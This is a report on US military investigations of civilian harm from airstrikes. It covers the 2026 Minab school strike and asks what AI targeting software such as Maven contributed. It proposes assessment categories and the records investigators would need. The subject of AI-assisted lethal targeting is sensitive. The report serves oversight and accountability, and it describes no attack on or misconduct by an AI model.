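In Yabisat, an industrial part of Mosul, US surveillance showed ten children playing near a suspected chemical-weapons plant. Analysts classed the children as "transient", meaning they were passing through and would be gone at night. A representative of the US Agency for International Development objected that parents would not let children stray far in a war, so the families probably lived there. Officials overruled her, and the strike in March 2016 killed 21 people who were sitting down to dinner. The later assessment recorded her warning but stated that intelligence had shown no civilian pattern of life at the target. It did recommend a full investigation of how the military had developed the target.

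The assessors often belonged to the command that had approved the strike, and sometimes to the unit that carried it out. After the July 2016 bombing of Tokhar, in northern Syria, the special operations task force that was responsible investigated itself and concluded that between seven and 24 civilians "intermixed with the fighters" might have died. Villagers told the New York Times that no fighters had been in the houses, and reporters documented more than 120 dead. By contrast, when different analysts in Qatar watched the video of a 2015 strike in Ramadi on a larger screen, they saw that the "heavy object" a man had been dragging into a building was a child.

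Some investigations take the original target identification for granted and repeat the labels from before the strike ("staging area", "headquarters") as if they were findings. This also distorts the statistics. The military's files attribute only 4 percent of cases to mistaken identity, whereas the Times found it to be a major factor in 17 percent of the incidents it visited, and that 17 percent accounted for nearly a third of the casualties across all the incidents visited. The two samples differ, but a reviewer who doesn't question the original identification is bound to find few mistaken identities. A reviewer who checks a vision model's label with the same model would have the same problem.

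### Findings that stop at the last human error

Some investigators attribute the harm to a mistake by the crew or analysts, or to bad luck, and look no further. In more than half of the cases the military found credible, someone had entered the target area after the weapon was on its way. Assessors usually treated these deaths as unavoidable. Individually they may have been, but more than a hundred of them suggest too few drones or too narrow a camera view. One review, of a February 2017 strike on a funeral in Mosul, did recommend an extra aircraft to watch the wider scene.

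The Kabul summary identifies confirmation bias, a fault in people's reasoning, and recommends a procedure to counter it. But Said stressed that his recommendations applied only to hurried defensive strikes in cities. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* asks why the military did not already have simple safeguards such as red-teaming, in which someone is assigned to argue against the prevailing view. The summary does not answer this question about the organisation.

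Software was already used to predict civilian harm in a 2015 strike on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. US planners changed the weapon and the aim until their collateral-damage model predicted no civilian deaths, which the Dutch air force required before it would drop the bombs. The factory exploded and killed as many as 70 people, many from displaced families squatting nearby. The planners had recorded a "shed" as the nearest civilian concern. They misjudged the blast, but an investigator would also need to know whether the model could account for explosives stored at the target, and whether anyone should have trusted a prediction of no deaths that had taken several attempts to reach.

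An inquiry has probably stopped too early if the only causes in its report are what individuals saw, believed or failed to notice, and its recommendations cover only training or vigilance. The assessment forms encouraged this because they had no boxes for specific causes and staff left most of the boxes for general causes empty.

### Lessons that reach no other unit

McNerney and colleagues found that even the people involved in an incident usually never saw the results of the investigation. Lawyers held the reports, partly because an inquiry can end in discipline. When commanders in Afghanistan wanted a study of past civilian casualties in 2009, the team had to collect the files from one command's legal office after another, and some lawyers warned them about sharing what they found. Reviews between 2009 and 2012 nonetheless identified recurring causes, commanders changed their tactics,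 and both the number and the rate of civilian casualties fell.

The military did not repeat this during the war on Islamic State. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered a study in December 2017, but Lewis, who worked on it, told the Times that almost all of his analysis of the files had been cut. Only a quarter of the assessments Khan read included any further review, recommendation or lesson. The Department of Defense's *Report on Civilian Casualty Policy* (2019) describes monthly reviews in which special operations forces studied their errors and passed on lessons. These reviews probably could not have achieved much, because the Times associated missing documents and omissions particularly with Talon Anvil, the special operations unit that ran much of the air war in Syria.

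Secrecy makes the problem worse. The Pentagon reviewed a 2019 strike by that unit that killed dozens of civilians in Baghuz, Syria. Inkstick's *The Failures of the Baghuz Strike Investigation* notes that the Pentagon classified the whole investigation and published a two-page summary. A full report should show who received the lessons, which a summary cannot do. If the report refers to no earlier incident and assigns nobody to carry out its recommendations, the next unit will probably make the same mistake. When the mistake involves software, the next unit may be using the same model, perhaps on the same day.

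### The military's defence

The Pentagon has reasonable answers to some of these criticisms. Capt. Bill Urban, then CENTCOM's spokesman, told the Times that investigators may be unable to reach a site or its witnesses in hostile territory, and that his command investigated every credible case. He also said that an honest mistake based on the best available information is not in itself grounds for discipline, which is legally correct.

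Raqqa was too dangerous to visit the week after a strike, but that doesn't explain why nobody went later or telephoned. Khan reached Qaiyara, near Mosul, about a month after the bombing there stopped, and her team visited nearly 100 sites in Iraq and Syria between 2016 and 2021. The US military can also investigate this way. The Department of War used site visits and witness interviews to assess a January 2018 raid in Al Baghdadi, Iraq, that killed eight civilians, although that was a ground operation in a country where the US had troops.

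Investigations are short of staff. A coalition official told McNerney and colleagues that reconstructing three days of strikes in Iraq took ten people with no other duties. But the military also caused some of its own difficulties. One official had to fly to another country to fetch a copy of a video database that the military had replaced. Staff shortages also can't explain some of the choices about which cases to pursue. Footage of a January 2017 strike in East Mosul showed four adults and four children moving inside the building between the first bomb and the second. The military accepted that eight civilians had died but ordered no further investigation.

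Some of the military's rejections must have been correct, since Islamic State made propaganda from civilian deaths and other air forces were bombing the same cities, but none of the three studies measured how many. Even a suspect source can be telling the truth. Islamic State's own video from Zerai showed rescuers carrying out the bodies whose existence the military denied for more than three years. About 37 percent of the claims the military accepted came from journalists or aid groups who had investigated on the ground, and in those cases the military's death tolls roughly matched theirs. A military worried about false claims has good reason to use such groups more.

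All three difficulties leave an inquiry uncertain and would justify a verdict of "unknown", but the military often recorded uncertainty as "not credible". McNerney and colleagues traced this to assessors who wanted positive proof in military imagery, though the rule required only that harm be more likely than not. One sign of improvement is that CENTCOM acknowledged 153 deaths in Yemen without a visit or an interview, which it might well have refused to do under the old habits.

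The defence is much weaker for targeting software. To learn what Maven displayed before a strike, an investigator doesn't need to enter hostile territory or assess the credibility of foreign witnesses, because the evidence, if anyone kept it, is on the military's own computers.

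## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit an elementary school during lessons. The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, a city in the southern province of Hormozgan, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood beside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and a US intelligence database still listed it as part of that compound.

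The Minab strike is the most direct test of whether an American inquiry can find out what software contributed to a strike. US forces used Maven throughout the campaign, and a general has led a full investigation, but the Pentagon has not released the report. Almost everything the public knows about the causes comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, and their accounts sometimes conflict.

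### The strike and the dead

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile, hitting the naval base next to the school. It concluded from satellite images and social media posts that a precision strike had damaged the school at around the same time. Joseph Dempsey, an analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, also identified the missile as a Tomahawk, though he did not rule out an unknown weapon, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. On 4 March, the US military showed reporters a map that marked a strike at Minab's location without naming the city.

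The number of missiles is less certain. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), from a news site openly hostile to the Trump administration, reports two. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, implies three. When AP (2026) reconstructed the attack in July, it could not establish how many missiles had hit the school or obtain a full list of the dead.

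Death tolls range from 155 to about 180. The most detailed comes from the Minab prosecutor, whose final count, as reported by Crust News, was 156: 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026), CNN's September report on the United Nations inquiry, used matching figures. In December, *‘No Child Should Pay the Price of War,’ Says UNICEF Official* (Wilkins, 2026) put the total at 155.

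Other Iranian sources give higher death tolls. On 20 November, Iran's mission to the UN commemorated 168 dead, according to Haberler's *İran'ın BM Daimi Temsilciliği Minab'daki okul saldırısında ölen 168 kişiyi unutmayacak* (2026). The introduction to Mohammadi's *The Children of Minab* (2026), an Iranian journalist's account of the school, also gives 168 dead, 110 of them students, although its headline gives 167 students. American sources also gave higher figures. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 deaths in March, and a group of US senators cited at least 175, about 120 of them children, in July.

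These sources report similar numbers of children killed and differ mainly on the number of adults. The senators' figures imply at least 55 adult deaths, compared with 35 in the prosecutor's count. The prosecutor's count is probably the best available because it shows who the dead were, but it comes from a government at war with the United States, and no independent body has published a list to check it against.

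### The reported causes

The outdated classification is the best supported of the reported causes. On 11 March, The New York Times reported, citing unnamed officials, that CENTCOM had fired on coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) database. The entry treated the school as part of the naval compound, although a wall had separated the two for about a decade. Ali and Stewart (2026) of Reuters also reported, citing their own sources, that outdated targeting data was behind the strike. No public document shows the entry.

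An intelligence analyst apparently noticed the mistake in 2019 and flagged changes at the site, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst used a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, and the information never reached commanders. Reviewers looked at the building several times afterwards without correcting the entry.

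A letter to Hegseth from Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, gives a harsher version (Senator Kaine's office, 2026). Kaine wrote that the analyst's concerns "were not heeded" and that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a legitimate target. He asked what formal procedure exists for reviewing a target after an analyst questions it. If the reviewers could not see the analyst's note, the military has to connect its systems, but that would not have saved the school if they saw the note and kept the target anyway. Kaine relied on press reports for his account of the analyst, so his letter is not independent evidence on that point.

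The New York Times, as cited by The Decoder, reported that the imagery was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, the year of the analyst's note and roughly three years after the wall went up. If those dates are right, the imagery's age can't be the whole explanation, because pictures from 2019 should already have shown a building separate from the base.

There is firmer evidence that the databases are weak. The main one, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, flagged long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative target database. When Bloomberg asked, a DIA spokesperson did not directly address the flaws or the delay and pointed to the thorough work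 of the agency's analysts.

Two other reported failures concern checks before the strike. Citing CNN, Press TV reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. This is potentially the most damaging claim in the case, but it needs caution because the original sources are anonymous and the account comes through Iranian state media. The second reported failure concerns vetting by the wider intelligence community, which is optional. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for this vetting. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said on the record that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, though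 he does not claim to have seen the inquiry.

CENTCOM also went into the war with its civilian-harm team reduced to one person. Official documents establish the wider cuts. One is the inspector general's review, which The Intercept covered in *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026). The link to Minab is an inference, since nobody has shown that a larger team would have examined this entry. But a specialist looking for schools near a naval base could easily have found this one. Reuters found that it had a website and had been visible online for years.

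Bloomberg reported on the causes again in September. Khaama Press' *تحقیقات پنتاگون درباره حمله به مکتب میناب ایران* (2026), a Persian summary by an Afghan news agency, says that Bloomberg described a series of failures in which the old classification played a part. The summary puts the dead at 268 children, 100 more than the total death toll given by Iran's own mission, so it is not a reliable source for details. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) attributes its account to unnamed officials involved in the internal inquiry.

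### What Maven may have contributed

On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's investigators had found flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and, in the words of Crust News, "an overreliance on AI". This is the only reported official finding on AI's role. Bloomberg relied on unnamed Pentagon sources, and other outlets summarised its report. Nobody has published the wording of the finding or said which system it concerns.

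"Overreliance" could mean that staff accepted a label on a screen without opening the intelligence behind it, which would be automation bias. It could also mean that commanders counted on the software to do work they no longer had the people for. An inquiry would probably recommend training or a better interface if it found automation bias, but it would have to recommend hiring people or striking fewer targets if it found a staff shortage.

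heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, from a German technology news site, cites media reports that Maven took over the wrong classification from the database. It also sees growing signs that the military used Maven to select the target. Its own reading is that the failure ran through the whole process, from data maintenance to the final decision. The first claim is plausible, since Maven merges data from many sources and would inherit any error in them. It is also less than a finding that Maven recommended the school.

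According to The Decoder, earlier press reports said that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, about as many as US forces struck. These figures do not show that nearly every target struck, including the school, came from the software, because both are approximate and a suggested target was not necessarily struck. The software could also have "suggested" a target only by ranking an entry that people had approved years before.

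That last possibility seems the most likely for Minab. The naval compound was a fixed site that the United States already had on file, so nobody needed a vision model to find it. If Maven contributed, it more likely ranked the entry high on a list or showed it beside newer data that made it look current. A reviewer could easily have mistaken the repeated label for fresh confirmation. Time pressure is a weaker explanation for this strike than for those later in the war, because planners normally have far longer to check targets for the first day of a campaign than targets that appear during it.

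In March, officials told The New York Times that the strike probably reflected a human error common in wartime. This is consistent with the October report, since trusting an unchecked label is also a human error.

The same software might have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. That check would probably have flagged a school with its own website. The Pentagon later announced an initiative on AI agents, which The Decoder describes as a step in that direction. Connecting more systems would help only if the connected data included corrections such as the 2019 note. Maven can already search libraries of intelligence reports, so an investigator would want to know whether it could reach the tool the analyst wrote in, and whether anyone searched.

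### The UN mission's finding

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported on 17 September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had launched an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime, according to the Reuters story in Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The experts judged the school to be a clearly identifiable civilian object and found no evidence of military use. They considered the failure to update the targeting databases and confirm the target more than negligence. In their view, US forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly.

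According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), the mission also concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building, and had not hit it by accident while attacking the base. If that is right, the missiles worked as intended and the mistake was choosing the building as a target. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had made the weaker claim that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

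The mission's evidence for what caused the strike is weaker than its evidence that the missiles were American. The experts asked to visit the site but did not get permission, The Jerusalem Post reported, citing the BBC. The passage Anzalone quotes on the cause refers to civil society organisations, which considered outdated intelligence and poor verification the most likely explanation. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

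Recklessness is the hardest part to establish without US records because it depends on what particular people knew. If commanders bypassed warnings about old data, as CNN's sources reportedly said, that would support the mission, but a note in a tool that nobody on the targeting staff could open would not. What Maven displayed could settle the question. An undated label would make it easier to believe that the operator had no reason for doubt, while a dismissed warning would be strong evidence that someone knew of the risk. The mission could not find out which of these, if either, was on the screen.

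### The Pentagon's inquiry, March to December

US officials knew within hours that their own forces were responsible, according to the officials Press TV cited in September. AP also reported that the military had evidence of this almost immediately. In public, President Trump first blamed Iran and suggested without evidence that it might have Tomahawks. On 9 March he said he would accept whatever the investigation showed. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that some defence officials had worried he might not.

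The preliminary finding leaked on 11 March. Two US officials told The Intercept that the United States had carried out the attack (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). The Pentagon then raised the inquiry to a command-directed investigation. Hegseth announced the investigation and said CENTCOM had designated a general as investigating officer. "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," he said (Fox 5 DC, *Iran girls school bombing*). The Pentagon has not named the general, who came from outside CENTCOM. Outside pressure began at the same time. Six Democratic senators demanded an explanation, and on 12 March eight UN experts called for independent investigations of specific attacks (Amnesty International, 2026).

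Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version in April and that CENTCOM has held it since, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. On 19 May Adm. Cooper said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). He also called it complex and promised to publish the findings. In June Trump told reporters that mistakes happen in war and that a report might come out as early as the next day, but it did not come out then. Officials might classify the report, in which case the public might never see it, according to an NBC News story reposted in Reader Supported News' *Pentagon*.

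On 17 June the Senate's draft defence bill proposed to freeze three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026). The money would be released once he handed over overdue reports, including "unredacted civilian harm investigations" (AP, 2026). Lawmakers again demanded the findings on 13 July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Senator Schiff's office (2026) published a letter of the same date requesting the complete investigation and a concrete plan to prevent a repeat, both by 20 July. Kaine wanted answers to his own questions by 14 August.

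In July, CNN reported that the military had finished the first two phases of review about a week after the strike but had not gone on to the usual third phase, a detailed intelligence review by the DIA. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes this as a delay, while Crust News says nobody had ever ordered the review. One official told CNN that CENTCOM had "locked down the investigation" and blocked others from looking into it.

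Another official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the Pentagon meant the independent inquiry to replace the third phase. The official said the two could not run together because the case needed investigators with no tie to the agencies involved in the strike. That is a fair point, since the DIA runs the database that held the wrong entry. But CNN's other source noted that a DIA review could have served as evidence, even though it would not have settled who was at fault. The official also said the inquiry was delayed after April because the failures went back years and involved many layers, so investigators had to look further. That is believable, since the database was built in the 1980s and a note from 2019 was missed.

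According to Crust News' summary of a Bloomberg story of 15 October, Hegseth's advisers had told staff that the Pentagon's report, all but finished for months, would not be published until after the midterm elections of 3 November at the earliest. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) quotes a policy analyst who says the administration did not want to remind voters of the deaths. Further fact-finding would justify a delay until the work was done, but it would not explain tying publication to the election. The claim about the advisers rests on unnamed sources.

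As of early December, more than nine months after the strike, the Pentagon does not appear to have released anything. On 6 December a senior UNICEF official visited the school with a delegation and called for accountability. The BBC compared the wait with those after US attacks on the Kunduz hospital in 2015, a car in Kabul in 2021 and a Baghdad shelter in 1991, and found that the Pentagon had given more detail sooner in each of those cases. It published a redacted report on Kunduz within seven months.

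### The AI's part in the public record

| Point | What the public record settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Use of Maven | US forces used it at full scale in the campaign | Whether anyone used it to select, rank or approve this target |
| The wrong label | A US database listed the school as military, according to unnamed officials in several news reports. The UN mission also found that the US had failed to update its databases | Whether Maven copied the label, as heise reports from other media, and how it displayed it |
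| Claude | Nothing specific to Minab. The Decoder cites reports of about 1,000 suggested targets on the first day | Whether the school was among them |
| Overreliance on AI | Nothing firm. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that investigators had found it, as Crust News relays | What the finding says, which system it concerns, and whose reliance it means |
| Warnings about old data | Nothing firm. Press TV, citing CNN, says commanders bypassed them | Whether the warnings appeared in Maven, and who dismissed them |
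| The 2019 note | Press reports agree that an analyst raised a concern | Whether Maven could search the tool that held it |
| Human checks | CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war | Whether it requested vetting, and how long anyone spent on this entry |
| Evidence | The inquiry interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post | Whether the military kept Maven's inputs, outputs and screen activity, and whether investigators examined them |

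## Opening the case: was AI involved?

Investigators have to find out whether there was an AI recommendation before they can determine what it contributed to a strike. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian harm assessments, including the files released to The New York Times, and found that none examined the technology used to choose the target (Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026)). Public knowledge of AI use in particular strikes has come instead from an official's interview and a journalist's book.

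### Al-Qaim, 2024

On the night of 2 February 2024, US aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three American service members in Jordan. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, had stepped out of his home in al-Qaim, near the Syrian border. A missile hit a parked car a few metres away and killed him.

Later that month Schuyler Moore, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, said in Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* that machine-learning algorithms had helped narrow down the targets for that night's strikes. She also said that Maven helped find potential targets but did not verify them, and that a person checked every step that involved AI.

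The military accepted al-Rawi's death in stages. According to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), a report in late 2024 found it "more likely than not" that the strike had killed two civilians, and another in July 2025 confirmed the death of one man. Between the two reports, an Air Force general signed a two-line letter of condolence to the family. The letter did not explain what had happened, and al-Rawi's brother says no payment followed.

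When Airwars and The Independent asked in 2026 whether AI had caused the error, a CENTCOM spokesperson first said that a "comprehensive internal investigation" had found no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson then said that CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described. If the second answer is true, the first is weak evidence that AI was not used, because investigators who could not tell whether the strike was on Moore's list could not rule AI out.

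Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, told The Independent that the second answer implies the military keeps no record of how a target was selected. That may be right, but there may also be a record that the spokesperson didn't know about. Moore was speaking about a whole night of strikes, so her interview doesn't prove that software picked this car either.

### Barisha, 2019

The military twice reviewed its attack on Barakat's van during the al-Baghdadi raid. Maven's role in detecting a vehicle there became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book.

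NPR sued to obtain the first review, a 14-page assessment from June 2020. The assessors decided that the three men showed hostile intent because they drove on after warning shots. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles per hour the driver would have had two or three seconds to react. The assessors did not contact Barakat. In an enclosed summary, an analyst recommended a top-secret annex with any intelligence that the men were fighters, but CENTCOM told NPR in 2023 that it had found no record of one. Such an annex would have been a natural place to explain how Maven's detection led to the attack.

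Neither NPR nor Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* mentions software in describing the assessment, although redactions in the released copy could hide a reference to it. The assessors counted missing metadata, the embedded data on when and where a picture was taken, against photographs from NPR, Airwars and social media. An equivalent question about the military's own evidence would have been which sensor and which software first picked out the van, and when.

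CENTCOM said in 2024 that the second review was "nearing the end" and would settle whether the men were civilians, according to NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024). The results remain unreleased. Barakat could describe the helicopters that attacked him, but he could not have known about a detection on someone's screen. A system that waits for victims or aid groups to allege that AI was involved will miss cases like his.

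### Somalia, 2015 to 2019

Statistics might show an effect that is not visible in single cases. Airwars counted 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm. He does not claim that it caused the increase, as Bot Mutiny's summary of his findings, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), notes.

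Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes, though deaths per strike also went up by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes with reported civilian casualties rose from roughly one in seven to more than one in five, but the samples are so small that the difference could easily be chance. However, the extra strikes may be partly due to Maven, since its purpose was to find more targets.

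The rules for strikes also changed in March 2017, when President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, according to Common Dreams (2017), the military had to show that a target threatened Americans and be nearly certain that no civilian bystander would die. Gen. Thomas Waldhauser, then head of Africa Command, had said the change would let his forces attack targets faster. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Amnesty International counted at least 35 strikes in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, according to the Mail & Guardian. Nearly all of the 2017 strikes must have come before Maven.

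Waldhauser told reporters in April 2017 that he would keep the near-certainty test for civilians despite the rule change, according to Informed Comment (2018). If he did, the new rules explain the extra strikes more easily than the extra deaths per strike.

The date Maven arrived also doesn't reliably show when it was used. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. Some of the 153 strikes therefore probably involved no AI, and outsiders can't tell which.

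The counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007. That is fewer than the 104 deaths in these four years alone, so the comparison seems to include weaker claims. It will be no easier to repeat with recent data, because Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports this change and the command's announcement of at least 104 strikes there in 2026.

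### When to ask, and what to ask

Assessors should ask whether AI was involved whenever an initial review matches a report of harm to a US strike, even if nobody has alleged that it was. This is the simplest rule, and it would not be a great burden, since Africa Command acted on only six reports in 2025.

A full AI inquiry, with technical staff and access to the saved data, should have a higher threshold. It should be opened if someone working on the target saw an AI output about it, or if the screening can't establish whether anyone did. It should also be opened if the target was mislabeled, if an official has credited AI with the operation, or if the same model or database entry has already led to civilian harm. New information should reopen a closed case, as it did for El Burr. Manson's account of Barisha would qualify.

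In April 2026 a group of US senators asked Hegseth whether the military had used AI "to identify, prioritize, or recommend" the targets at Minab and at Lamerd, another Iranian city where a missile hit a school and sports hall (Office of Senator Luján (2026)). The wording is good because it names functions and not products. But it invites a yes or no, and an official could truthfully answer "no" if the software had only displayed an old entry that everyone trusted. Four narrower questions would be harder to avoid:

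1. Which systems did people have open when they worked on this target, from its first entry in a database to the strike? Asking only about the Maven Smart System would miss a lot. The vision models run by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) had 20,000 active users in 2025, who reached them through more than 35 tools (Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025)). Early users usually saw the detections inside whatever program they already used for drone video.
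2. Which AI outputs did those people look at? A system can be installed and ignored, as in Somalia. Outputs that someone saw and dismissed count too, because one of them may have been a warning.
3. What data fed those outputs? A detection from live video and a database entry several years old can sit side by side on the same map, and only the old entry would explain an error like the one reported at Minab.
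4. Did the software rank or filter targets, or only display them? Moore's interview leaves this unclear, since "narrowing down" targets is a kind of filtering. She also said that a recommendation engine tested in late 2023 often did worse than people at proposing the order of attack. By 2025 the NGA's director was describing a Maven that could make 1,000 recommendations an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets" (The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026)). If software dismisses targets, investigators need to see what it dismissed as well as what it kept.

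This order saves work, because if the logs show that nobody had an AI system open at any stage, investigators can skip the other three questions. It also separates AI's role from blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes Palantir's system as recommending sites to hit, and humans could still be to blame if that is true.

Investigators have to ask several groups whether AI was involved. Targeting staff and aircrew can say what they opened and saw, though investigators should check their memories against the logs. The NGA should answer questions about the vision models, and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office should answer those about the Maven Smart System. Contractors such as Palantir may have to explain how a ranking works. The commander who approved the strike should then sign the combined answer. Dorsey argues that a state has a responsibility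 to know whether it used AI in any of its strikes, and a signature would assign that responsibility to a particular person. In al-Rawi's case, the answer came from a spokesperson two years later, and CENTCOM did not tell Airwars whether investigators had consulted Moore's office.

### Used, not used or unknown

| Entry | When assessors should record it | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Used | A log or a witness shows that someone working on the target saw an AI output about it. On Manson's account, Barisha belongs here | A full AI inquiry. The entry gives the type of output and does not imply that it caused the harm |
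| Not used | Someone has checked the logs for every stage and found no AI output that anyone saw | The entry names the person who checked and the systems they covered |
| Unknown | Everything else, including missing logs and a bare "no indication". Al-Rawi's strike belongs here, as do most of those in Somalia | The entry gives the reason, a person responsible for resolving it and a deadline. The command keeps all data as if AI had been used |

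The "unknown" row needs the strongest safeguards, because assessors who marked deaths "not credible" when they were unsure could just as easily mark software "not used" for the same reason.

"Unknown" is the more accurate entry for al-Rawi's strike because there is no identified output for investigators to examine. Moore's interview could be enough to record the strike as "used" under the "more likely than not" test, and applying that test here might seem more consistent. But "unknown" leads to the same full inquiry.

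### An AI entry in every strike file

Screening strikes for AI involvement only after they harm civilians can't produce the comparison that Airwars attempted in Somalia. That comparison also requires knowing whether AI was involved in strikes that harmed no civilians, so the military would have to record AI involvement in every strike file. Without these records, no one can test claims by supporters or critics of AI targeting. A Palantir spokesperson, for example, told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven is critical to protecting civilians. One Maven team member blamed the deaths in the 2021 Kabul strike on Google's resistance to the project, since the military carried out that strike without Maven's help.

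Workload is a serious objection if people have to fill in the entry by hand. The Iran campaign averaged about 340 targets a day, so at five minutes per entry the work would take about 28 hours of staff time daily. Hurried staff would also make mistakes, as they did when typing in strike logs during the war on Islamic State. But software can write most of the entry. The NGA already puts an automatic label, "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), on products that no human has touched, and the label shows whether a machine analysed the image, distributed the result or both (Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*). An entry for strikes would be harder to automate because it has to track an AI output through several people and programs. Still, the label shows that a US agency can routinely record AI's part in its work without extra paperwork.

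Secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold a record of AI's involvement from the public than to leave it out of the strike file. Strike files are already classified, so adding a field to them would reveal nothing. The number of strikes that Maven's algorithms aided in Iraq and Syria also remains classified, Shabibi notes, and Kraus writes that the project has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years. Publication could carry a risk, because snow, dense foliage and decoys are known to confuse Maven, and an enemy who learned which strikes began with a detection could work out what else confuses it. But it is hard to argue that AI's involvement alone is always too sensitive to disclose, when Moore discussed it on the record within weeks of the al-Qaim strikes.

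A compromise would be to publish, in the annual casualty report to Congress, how many of the year's harmful strikes fell into each category. That would cost little, since the Department of Defense (2025) estimated that its report on 2024 cost about $2,450 to produce. In a year with only two or three incidents, the totals would almost identify individual strikes, so the breakdown might have to go to congressional committees in a classified annex.

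The entry could also become useless if nearly every target passes through the Maven Smart System, because it would almost always read "used". It would not distinguish a strike that began with a vision model's detection from one where staff only looked at a map. The entry therefore has to give the type of output and point to the strike record, where investigators can find the output itself.

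## Keeping the records an investigator will need

An AI entry in a strike file helps an investigator only if somebody kept the output it refers to. That output belongs in the strike record, which consists of the saved inputs, software versions, outputs, screen activity and approvals for one strike. The military has not said publicly how much of this Maven saves. CENTCOM's answers about the al-Rawi strike suggest its staff could not look up what software had contributed to a strike.

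### What to save

Suppose software ranks the warehouse from the earlier example for attack because the database still lists it as a missile store, and a strike on it kills patients in the clinic that moved in last year. An investigator would need eight things to work out what the software contributed.

| What to save | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The input data as it stood at that moment: video, images, reports and a copy of the database entry | Was the mistake already in the data, or did the software introduce it? |
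| The age of each database entry: when someone last reviewed it, and the date of the imagery they used | Did anyone have good reason to trust the entry? |
| The version of every model and program involved | Which software should investigators test, and which other strikes relied on it? |
| Prompts and settings, including the supplier's hidden instructions and any confidence cut-off | Did the set-up produce the recommendation, or hide a warning? |
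| Every output, including those that people rejected or never opened | What else did the software propose, and did it flag a doubt? |
| What the operator saw and clicked, with times | Was the warning on the screen, and how long did anyone look at it? |
| Overrides, with the reason for each | Who changed a label or ranking, and was the software right before the change? |
| Approvals, with the version of the target file that each person approved | What did the approver know, and did anything change before the strike? |

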